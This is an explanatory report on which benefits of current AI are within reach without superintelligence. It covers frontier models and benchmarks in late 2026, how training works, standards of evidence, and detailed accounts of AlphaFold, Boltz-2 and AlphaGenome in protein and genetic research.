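# What current AI can deliver without superintelligence: science, medicine, robots and work

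## What counts as current AI, and what counts as a benefit within reach

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that deals with tasks that would otherwise take human thought, such as finding a tumour on a scan, translating a sentence or planning a route. Since the early 2010s, most of its progress has come from training neural networks on large amounts of data. Such systems now predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, drive taxis and write software. Several of the companies that make them want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. They often justify the effort by saying it would benefit medicine and science.

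Some of the hoped-for benefits of AI may not need superintelligence. This now matters in practice because some people want to slow the frontier, which means both the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of making more capable ones. Supporters of a slowdown picture a period of consolidation, in which frontier progress stops or slows while people study, regulate and use the models they already have. The loss from a ten-year pause in frontier progress would depend on how many of the benefits could come in the meantime from existing systems, or from narrow ones that engineers build with the same methods.

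### Kinds of system

A narrow scientific model learns from one kind of scientific data and makes one kind of prediction. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Other narrow models forecast the weather or estimate the effect of a variant, a difference between one person's DNA sequence and a reference genome.

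A general-purpose model can attempt many kinds of task. Most such models are built on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American developer Anthropic, is one of the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits it with migrating software, designing three working electronic devices and solving two open problems in black hole physics.

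A general-purpose model becomes an agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser, and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing websites among the model's uses. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Robot makers use a related system, the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

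The line between narrow and general AI has begun to blur. Anthropic sells its newest general model in two versions, Fable, which is available to everyone, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations it has vetted. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 correctly predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus shells. This is similar to the work done with AlphaFold, a narrow system.

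Nobody has built a superintelligence, and people disagree about whether the idea makes sense. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of it incoherent in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By contrast, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year.

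### How training works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of them. Engineers begin with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. For a protein model, each example is a sequence and the answer is a shape measured in a laboratory. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text and the answer is the next word or piece of a word. The training program runs an example through the network and expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then uses calculus to find, for every weight *w*, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, *w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the network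 gives good answers on examples that were not in its training data.

To make a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to images, molecular structures or weather maps and train a network to remove it. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a new image, structure or forecast is left. General-purpose models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the steps behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

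Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where answers are quick and easy to score. A program can check a proof or run code in seconds, but it has no comparable way to grade a research plan or a difficult conversation with a patient. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress elsewhere may have been slower.

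### The frontier in December 2026

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three releases within ten days: Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. The most striking results are in mathematics. Anthropic says its new model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the same issue, he calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

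The best-known yardstick for agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to a press account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

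Figures from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

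The two measures differ widely, with a week on one and a few hours on the other. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to the tests, because a task that a machine can mark tends to be more clearly defined than real work. METR's update lends him some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam also thinks the gap is widening. He may be right, though the real-work figures, while still low, are rising fast. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

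"Current" AI is hard to define because new models come out often and companies hold some back. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi newspaper, counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, 12 of them in the six weeks to 18 November. Rodriguez reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and saw three models better than any the public has used. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research. That would be an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. The estimate is open to doubt because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence and the measurements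 cover tasks that are easy to grade. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published test scores as showing improvement only about 1.4 times as fast.

The most workable definition of "current" AI is any system that exists in December 2026, released or not, though unreleased systems call for caution because outsiders can neither check nor use them. A model's performance also depends on the software around it, so results can improve even when the model itself doesn't change. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with a specialised layer that rival developers cannot use. Engineers could still make gains of this kind if development of more advanced models stopped.

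### The test for a benefit within reach

A benefit is within reach if it meets two conditions:

1. The system has worked in a controlled study or in real use.
2. What remains to be done is trials, manufacturing, data, regulation or adoption, and does not require a far more capable AI.

Adoption here means the spread of a technology into actual use.

When a model proposes a promising drug molecule, the benefit fails the first condition until a study shows that the molecule helps patients. A household robot that clears a table but breaks every tenth plate probably fails the second, because it lacks skill. The second condition takes judgment and is easier to get wrong, since an engineer may think that a system only needs more data and find out years later that it needed a better kind of model. A benefit can still pass the test if it requires new data or new narrow models made with existing methods,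 but not if it requires a general leap in ability.

A benefit can count as within reach and still be slow to arrive. The bottleneck, the slowest necessary step between a result and a benefit, limits how soon people get it. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients, a machine that did the design work in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to about eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of AI on delays of this kind. They separate the invention of new methods from product development and adoption, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of electricity in factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around power that could go wherever they needed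 it, which took 40 years. If AI follows the same course, people would still be learning to use existing models after ten years without a new frontier model. Narayanan says the comparison holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He and Kapoor argue against drastic interventions based on fear of superintelligence, and they do not conclude that anyone should halt frontier development.

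### Levels of evidence

Claims about AI rest on three levels of evidence. The first is a laboratory or benchmark result, such as Anthropic's virus shells, which shows that a system can do something under test conditions. The second is a measured effect on people, such as fewer deaths, fewer injuries or hours saved. The third is use by large numbers of people in ordinary conditions.

A technology can reach wide use without anyone having measured its effect. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5 times between 20 April and 22 November 2026, but this doesn't show whether the users did better work. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to use. Across 19 kinds of department, OpenAI found a correlation of 0.34 between a model's gains on a benchmark of professional tasks and the growth in its use, so the gains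 account for about 12% of the variation in that growth.

Effects on people are hard to measure because those who get something new usually differ from those who do not. Patients at a rich hospital that uses AI, for example, might do better even without it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to a treatment or comparison group by chance. This spreads age, wealth, severity of illness and even unrecorded factors about evenly between the groups, so researchers can attribute a remaining difference in outcome to the treatment, within a margin of error.

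Halving that margin takes four times as many people, so small effects need big trials. Suppose that 10% of patients have a heart attack under standard care and a new drug cuts that to 5%. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm if the drug does nothing and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), researchers need about 430 people in each group. If the drug only cuts the rate to 8%, they need about 3,200. In either case, they have to wait for the heart attacks to happen. Outside medicine, a randomised trial is often impossible. For example, driverless taxis aren't assigned to city streets at random, so researchers compare crash rates and disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

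New drugs go through human trials in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for harm and settle on a dose. In phase 2, they look for first signs of an effect, usually in a hundred or more patients. In phase 3, they try to prove the effect in large groups, often thousands of people, nearly always with random assignment. Regulators rely most on phase 3 results when deciding whether a company may sell the drug. A good phase 2 result is a measured effect on people, but an uncertain one, because chance can strongly affect results in small groups. Many drugs that look promising in phase 2 fail in phase 3.

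## AlphaFold: predicting the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold is the best-known narrow scientific model, and it has been around long enough for economists to study its effect on research. Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, the version that made it famous, in late 2020. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a biochemist who designs new proteins.

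### What a protein's shape is worth

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, in an order set by a gene. Nearly all organisms use the same 20 kinds. Some amino acids attract each other and others repel, so the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called protease to copy itself. Structural biologists published the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists used it to design molecules that fit into the enzyme and block it. American regulators approved the first drug of this type, saquinavir, in 1995 (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

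A protein's sequence can be read cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape is slow and expensive. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers crystallize copies of the protein, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Hill and Stein estimate that one structure takes months to years of work and costs about $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have published the shapes of around 130,000 distinct proteins, while databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

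A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. In 1969, the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking them all at 10¹³ a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Real proteins fold far too quickly to be searching this way, but for half a century nobody could calculate their final shapes.

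### How AlphaFold 2 gets from sequence to shape

AlphaFold 2 avoids the search by using evidence from evolution. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The user supplies an amino-acid sequence. The software looks through databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that each column holds the same position in different versions of the protein. Biologists call this a multiple sequence alignment.

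The alignment contains clues about which positions touch. Suppose position 30 has a positive charge and position 85, which lies against it in the folded protein, has a negative one. A mutation that makes position 30 negative pushes the two apart and may ruin the protein, unless another mutation makes position 85 positive. Organisms with only one of the two changes tend to leave fewer descendants. Over many species, columns 30 and 85 therefore change together, although the positions are 55 places apart on the chain. The clue is imperfect, because two positions that don't touch can also change together if both touch a third.

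The network sorts this out with two tables of numbers. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The pair table has a cell for every pair of positions, and its numbers come to describe where the two lie relative to each other. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer, updates both tables again and again. Each block does three main things:

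1. It passes evidence from the alignment table to the pair table. For positions *i* and *j*, it multiplies numbers from the two columns within each sequence *s* and adds up the results, roughly *z*ᵢⱼ ← *z*ᵢⱼ + *W* Σₛ (*a*ₛᵢ ⊗ *b*ₛⱼ). Here *z* is the cell in the pair table, *a* and *b* come from the two columns, and *W* is a set of weights learned in training. Columns that change together leave a trace in the sum.
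2. It makes the pair table more consistent. If position 30 is 5 ångströms from position 85 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and 85 is 5 ångströms from 140, then 30 and 140 can be at most 10 ångströms apart. The block updates each pair using the other two sides of such triangles.
3. It uses the pair table to adjust which columns of the alignment it compares next.

Earlier methods passed evidence from the alignment to the pairs only once. In AlphaFold, a tentative shape can change how the network processes the alignment, which can then improve the shape. For one protein in the 2020 tests, the network found the right shape early. For another, from the coronavirus, it changed the shape several times and needed almost all of its blocks.

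A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly shifts and turns them. The pieces don't have to stay joined in a chain while it does this, so it can correct every part of the protein at once. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one kind of amino acid to another. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input.

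Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. They then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network from scratch on both the experimental and predicted structures. This made the final model considerably more accurate.

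### How to read the confidence score

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The underlying test compares a predicted structure with the real one. For each amino acid, it calculates the share of distances to atoms within 15 ångströms that the prediction got right, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. When nobody has measured the real structure, AlphaFold estimates what the result would have been. Jumper and colleagues checked these estimates on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 with the true scores.

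A score above 90 means very high confidence, and one between 70 and 90 usually means that the backbone of the chain is about right. Between 50 and 70, the prediction should be treated with caution. Below 50, the predicted shape is close to meaningless, often because that stretch of the protein has no fixed shape. The score measures only local accuracy, so two halves of a protein may both score 95 while their position relative to each other is very uncertain. AlphaFold therefore gives a separate estimate, the predicted aligned error, of how well it has placed one part relative to another.

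### The blind test of 2020

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest for researchers in this field, has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, give the entrants only the sequences, and score the predictions against the real shapes. The usual score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. Hill and Stein report that the winners' average rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 came close to 90 at CASP14 in 2020, the score that assessors had long treated as equal to an experimental result.

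Jumper and colleagues also give the error as a distance. They lay the predicted backbone over the real one, measure the gap *d* at each amino acid, and take the root-mean-square, √(Σ*d*²/*N*), over the best-fitting 95% of amino acids. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was 2.8 ångströms. On 3,144 protein chains from outside the contest, AlphaFold 2's median error rose to 1.46 ångströms, which is still very good.

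### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Proteins work by interacting with other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 could only predict the structures of proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, which include most drugs.

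AlphaFold 2's floating pieces suit amino acids but not arbitrary chemicals, so AlphaFold 3's developers replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which turns a random cloud of individual atoms into a structure. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (2026) explains that a simpler module, the Pairformer, also replaced the Evoformer in the earlier stage. The Pairformer works on the pair table alone, so the alignment matters less than before.

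*Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* (2025), a review of the field, reports that AlphaFold 3 is much more accurate than traditional docking software, which tries to fit a small molecule into a protein of known shape. The review also finds a clear improvement in predictions for antibodies and their targets. However, models that use diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, often produce impossible chemistry, such as overlapping atoms. Researchers can use AlphaFold 3 for free on a public server, with a limit of 30 predictions a day as of 2025, but the terms restrict commercial use.

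### What the predictions did for research

In July 2021, Google DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put 365,000 predicted structures online, including nearly every human protein. A year later, they had more than 200 million, covering almost every protein sequence known at the time. The database is free but leaves out viral proteins for safety reasons.

Google DeepMind (2025) says that more than 200,000 papers have built AlphaFold 2 into their methods. *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), gives a similar figure, but that count includes papers that cite AlphaFold only through another paper. The study found nearly 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly. About 68% of those, or about 28,000, cite it for its methods.

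Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also tried to measure how AlphaFold affected its users' work. They used data on 5 million publications, patents and protein structures to compare researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. Since researchers who adopt any fashionable new method may do well, they also compared AlphaFold users with researchers who had built on other recent advances, some involving AI and some not. They matched researchers on their earlier careers as well. AlphaFold users submitted new experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate than the baseline, and at a higher rate than users of the other advances. Their proteins also tended to be less like those already known. The rise in publications was only 2.5%.

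The 45% to 49% may overstate AlphaFold's effect. Laboratories chose whether to use it, and the matching can't remove every difference in money or ambition between them. The Innovation Growth Lab also acknowledges support from Google DeepMind for the work, which it describes as independent. In a working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Hill and Stein looked at the whole field and found that the number of experimental structures hardly changed after 2021. Both results can be true if AlphaFold users were a small part of the field, or if laboratories that were already speeding up adopted it sooner. Another study, cited by Hill and Stein, gives some support to the second explanation, as it found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use AlphaFold.

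The flat total also means that AlphaFold hasn't replaced experiments, but it has made some of them easier. To turn X-ray data into a structure, crystallographers like to start from the known shape of a similar protein. For unusual proteins there often wasn't one, but now they can start from a prediction. By early 2024, when researchers solved a structure from a starting shape but had no similar experimental structure to use, they reported using an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

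The best evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research comes from a natural experiment in the same paper. Hill and Stein took about 547,000 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators select proteins for their biological importance. Some 8% already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little. For the rest, it was new information. They then compared how fast the number of papers about each group grew, leaving out papers that only reported a structure:

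effect = (papers on unsolved proteins after ÷ before) ÷ (papers on solved proteins after ÷ before) − 1

The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. The comparison doesn't separate extra research from research that moved from other proteins, but either way scientists began to study proteins they had neglected.

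But when Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, an early step in finding a drug, they saw no shift towards proteins with newly predicted shapes. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. One plausible explanation is that a company wants to know that a protein plays a part in a disease before it looks for something to block it, and a shape alone does not establish that. If this is right, AlphaFold removed one bottleneck, and the next is finding out which proteins play a part in a disease, which takes years of work on cells and animals.

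### From a prediction to a finding

One discovery about fertilisation shows how much of that work remains after a good prediction. Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna had found a protein on zebrafish eggs, Bouncer, that sperm need in order to attach, but did not know what on the sperm recognised it. *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (Deneke, Blaha and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team looked for partners using a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins. It paired each of four sperm proteins already known to matter with about 1,400 others from zebrafish testes, giving some 5,600 pairs, which would be very laborious to test by hand.

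AlphaFold gives each pair a confidence score for its prediction of how the two proteins fit together. One of the top pairs was Izumo1 and Spaca6, two of the known proteins. Another was Izumo1 and Tmem81, which nobody had connected with fertilisation. When the researchers entered all three, AlphaFold predicted that they would form a single complex with a cleft that Bouncer would fit into.

The team's preprint, *A conserved fertilization complex of Izumo1, Spaca6, and Tmem81 mediates sperm-egg interaction* (2023), reports the laboratory work that followed. Zebrafish and mice without the Tmem81 gene grew up healthy, but the males were sterile. Putting the gene back in the testes restored their fertility. The zebrafish sperm swam normally and reached the egg but could not hold on to it, while the mouse sperm held on but could not fuse with it. Zebrafish sperm that lacked any one of the three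 proteins had lost nearly all of the other two, as expected if the three hold each other in place. When the researchers pulled Tmem81 out of sperm, the other two came with it.

For the published version, the team changed the amino acids at the predicted contact points and found that male zebrafish need the complex to be fertile. It also put the sperm proteins on the surface of human cells grown in a dish. Bouncer stuck to cells that carried both Izumo1 and Spaca6, but not to cells with only one of them. The human versions of the three sperm proteins also bound to one another.

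Another group made a similar prediction at about the same time. *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* (2024) proposed a complex of five proteins, again including TMEM81. The journal's reviewers listed the lack of experimental evidence as a weakness and pointed to the Vienna group's tests. Both groups used AlphaFold, but only the Vienna group also did lab work, including experiments in fish and mice.

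### Binding strength and new proteins

A drug has to fit its target and bind tightly enough to work at a dose people can tolerate. Chemists express the strength of binding as an energy. Near room temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes that strength tenfold, so a small error in the calculated energy can make a useless molecule look like a good one. The most accurate calculations simulate how the atoms move, which is too slow for large collections of molecules.

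Boltz-2, an open model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the drug company Recursion and others, estimates both shape and binding strength (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025, *Boltz-2*). It first predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together, much as AlphaFold 3 does but slightly less accurately. An extra module, trained on millions of laboratory measurements, then estimates how likely the molecule is to bind and how strongly. On a standard set of tests, R&D World reports that these estimates had a correlation of 0.62 with the measured strengths, compared with 0.72 for full physical simulation. Boltz-2 needed about a thousandth of the computation.

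Independent tests have been less favorable. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, ran Boltz-2 on 38,482 compounds aimed at a coronavirus enzyme or a cancer target and compared the results with their own physical simulations. Agreement was weak to moderate over the whole set, and there was no significant correlation among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each target. The researchers also often found molecules with the wrong number of hydrogen atoms.

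This test is harsh because the simulations can also be wrong, and because any correlation shrinks when the compounds being compared have similar scores. But chemists face the same kind of comparison when they choose which compound to make next from a shortlist of promising ones. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found Boltz-2 good at separating binders from non-binders and less good at ranking them. It seems useful for ruling out bad candidates, but much less useful for choosing the best one.

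Protein designers start with the shape they want and look for a sequence that will fold into it, the reverse of structure prediction. RFdiffusion, which Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published in 2023, is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a new protein backbone. A designer can hold a target in place, such as part of a virus, so that the new backbone forms against it. A second network proposes sequences for the backbone. The designer then runs a structure predictor such as AlphaFold on each sequence and discards those predicted to fold into a different shape. In January 2025, Baker and his collaborators reported in *Nature* that proteins they had designed this way protected mice from lethal doses of a snake-venom toxin. The proteins still need human trials before doctors can use them to treat snakebites.

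### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for a protein, but many proteins have several. An enzyme may close around its target, or a channel in a cell membrane may open and shut. Hill and Stein note that experimenters can, for example, add a drug or change the acidity to catch a protein in the shape that matters for its job. Newer models do somewhat better than AlphaFold here. Passaro and colleagues trained Boltz-2 partly on simulations of moving proteins, and it predicts fairly well how much each part of a protein jiggles, though large changes of shape are harder to predict.

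Some proteins, or long stretches of them, have no stable shape to predict. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues obtained confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, and the lack of a stable shape accounts for a good part of the rest. A better model would not remove that part of the gap.

AlphaFold can also be wrong when its confidence is high. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were in meaningfully wrong positions. Someone designing a drug to fit a pocket a few ångströms wide would want to check those positions first.

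AlphaFold is poor at judging single mutations. Changing one amino acid in 300 barely changes the alignment, so the predicted shape stays almost the same, even when the mutation would make the real protein unfold. This limits its use for patients with genetic diseases, who often want to know what one change does. Other models, including AlphaGenome, predict the effects of genetic changes more directly.

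The models are also less accurate on molecules unlike any in their training data. Drug chemists often work with such molecules because they are looking for new compounds. Antibodies pose a similar problem, and Passaro and colleagues found that Boltz-2 was still less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on those that bind to unfamiliar targets.

### Why this problem suited AI

AlphaFold relies on data that biologists spent fifty years collecting, though few of them had AI in mind. The Protein Data Bank opened in the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. Solving its roughly 130,000 distinct proteins again would cost about $13 billion, at $100,000 each. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, an essay on a medical prize for AlphaFold, also stresses how much the developers owed to decades of experiments. Genome sequencing supplied the huge collections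 of related sequences that AlphaFold uses for its alignments.

A computer could also check predicted structures against measured ones. A training program can calculate how far each predicted atom is from its measured position and reduce that error. CASP entrants could not tune their methods to the answers because nobody had published them, so when AlphaFold 2 won, its rivals had little room to argue that the test was unfair.

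Binding strength lacks some of these advantages. Public databases hold millions of measurements, but laboratories made them under different conditions, and Passaro and colleagues had to discard or standardise much of the data before training on it. They also tested Boltz-2 on a CASP binding contest after it had ended. Boltz-2 beat all the entries, but this is weaker evidence than winning with predictions made before the results were known. The more useful investment here might be a large set of binding measurements made in one standard way, with some held back for testing. That would take money and several years of laboratory work, but not a more capable general-purpose model.

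## AlphaGenome and Evo 2: predicting the effects of genetic changes

A person's genome has about 3 billion letters and typically differs from the reference genome in 4 to 5 million places. Nearly all of these variants are harmless, but a single one can make a child seriously ill. AlphaFold is little help in finding that variant, because it predicts the effects of single mutations poorly and most variants don't alter a protein. Two other narrow models, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome and the Arc Institute's Evo 2, work directly on DNA.

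### Why most variants are hard to read

Only 1% to 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Variants in this DNA are fairly easy to interpret, because biologists know which amino acid each group of three letters stands for. The rest of the genome includes the sequences that control when a gene is active, in which cells and how strongly, and biologists have no comparable set of rules for reading it. More than 98% of observed human variants are non-coding, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026).

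To find variants linked to a common disease, researchers compare the DNA of many people with and without it. Roughly nine in ten of the variants they find are non-coding, largely because most of the genome is non-coding. Natural selection probably explains some of the rest. A variant that badly damages an important protein tends to die out, while one that makes a gene slightly less active can persist and become common. The comparison rarely shows which variant contributes to the disease. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so patients who share a harmful variant usually share the harmless ones near it.

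A non-coding variant can act in several ways. Cells pack most of their DNA tightly and can use only the open stretches, and a variant may open or close one. It may weaken an enhancer, a piece of DNA that boosts a gene's activity, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of letters away. It may also disrupt splicing, in which the cell takes the RNA copy of a gene, cuts out the parts it doesn't need and joins up the rest. The same variant may affect the heart and do nothing in the brain.

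### How AlphaGenome scores a variant

Laboratories can measure how much RNA each part of the genome produces, how open the DNA is and which proteins attach to it. AlphaGenome predicts these measurements from the DNA sequence. It accepts up to a million letters and, for human DNA, returns 5,930 sets of predictions for different tissues and cell types.

Earlier models gave up either range or detail. SpliceAI predicted splicing letter by letter but took in no more than about 10,000 letters. Borzoi took in about 500,000 but predicted only averages over blocks of 32 letters. AlphaGenome combines range and detail by changing resolution as it processes the sequence. Its first layers detect short patterns and compress the sequence into coarser blocks. The middle layers compare blocks that are far apart, such as those containing an enhancer and the gene it controls. The last layers expand the result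 back to single letters. The long range is useful because 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs fit within a million letters.

Avsec and colleagues trained a group of models on measurements from human and mouse cells. They then trained one final model to reproduce the group's combined predictions on randomly mutated DNA. When they left the mutations out of this training, the final model was worse at predicting the effects of variants.

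To score a variant, AlphaGenome runs the sequence once with the reference letter and once with the patient's letter, then compares the outputs. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, a study of a blood-group gene by another team, describes the calculation for gene activity:

score = log(predicted activity with the variant ÷ predicted activity without it)

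A score of zero means no change, and a negative score means the variant makes the gene less active. For splicing, the score is the largest change at any place where the cell cuts or joins the RNA. Scoring a variant on all measurements takes less than a second on one high-end chip, so a laboratory could score thousands of a patient's variants in an afternoon.

### A worked example from leukaemia

In some patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, mutations near a gene called *TAL1* make the gene too active. One of these mutations, about 7,500 DNA letters from the gene, replaces a single C with ACG. It doesn't alter any protein, so a test that covered only coding DNA would miss it.

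Avsec and colleagues ran AlphaGenome on the sequence with and without the mutation. They had no measurements from the cell type in which the cancer starts, so they used predictions for a related blood-forming cell. With the mutation, AlphaGenome predicted more of the chemical marks of active DNA at the site, fewer of the marks that silence DNA near the start of *TAL1*, and more *TAL1* RNA. Earlier experiments had found a new enhancer at that position.

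The team then changed the letters around the site one at a time to see how each change affected the prediction. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters had any predicted effect on *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the letters that affected the prediction formed a binding site for MYB, a protein that activates genes. Laboratory researchers had worked out the same mechanism in 2014. AlphaGenome also identified a second possible binding site nearby, whose role is still unknown.

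The developers knew the answer when they chose this case, but they used random insertions of the same length as a control. The cancer mutations raised predicted *TAL1* activity more than the random insertions did, and the difference was largest in the cell types relevant to this leukaemia.

### How good the predictions are

AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available rival in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what genetic variants do, losing only to an older splicing model called Pangolin. It also outperformed the best rival in 22 of 24 tests of predicting measurements on stretches of DNA that it had not trained on. Some of the wins were narrow, and AlphaGenome's developers assembled both sets of tests.

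Although AlphaGenome is the best model, it isn't accurate enough for a doctor who needs an answer about one particular variant. One test used variants that statistical studies had tied to higher or lower gene activity. Given one variant of each kind, AlphaGenome could tell which was which about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for Borzoi. It predicted the size of an effect much less accurately than the direction. Across 17,675 variants, predicted and observed effects had a correlation of 0.50, but when Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared only the sizes, the correlation was 0.10. The model did considerably better on the variants for which it predicted the largest effects, so it can help researchers choose which variants to test in the laboratory.

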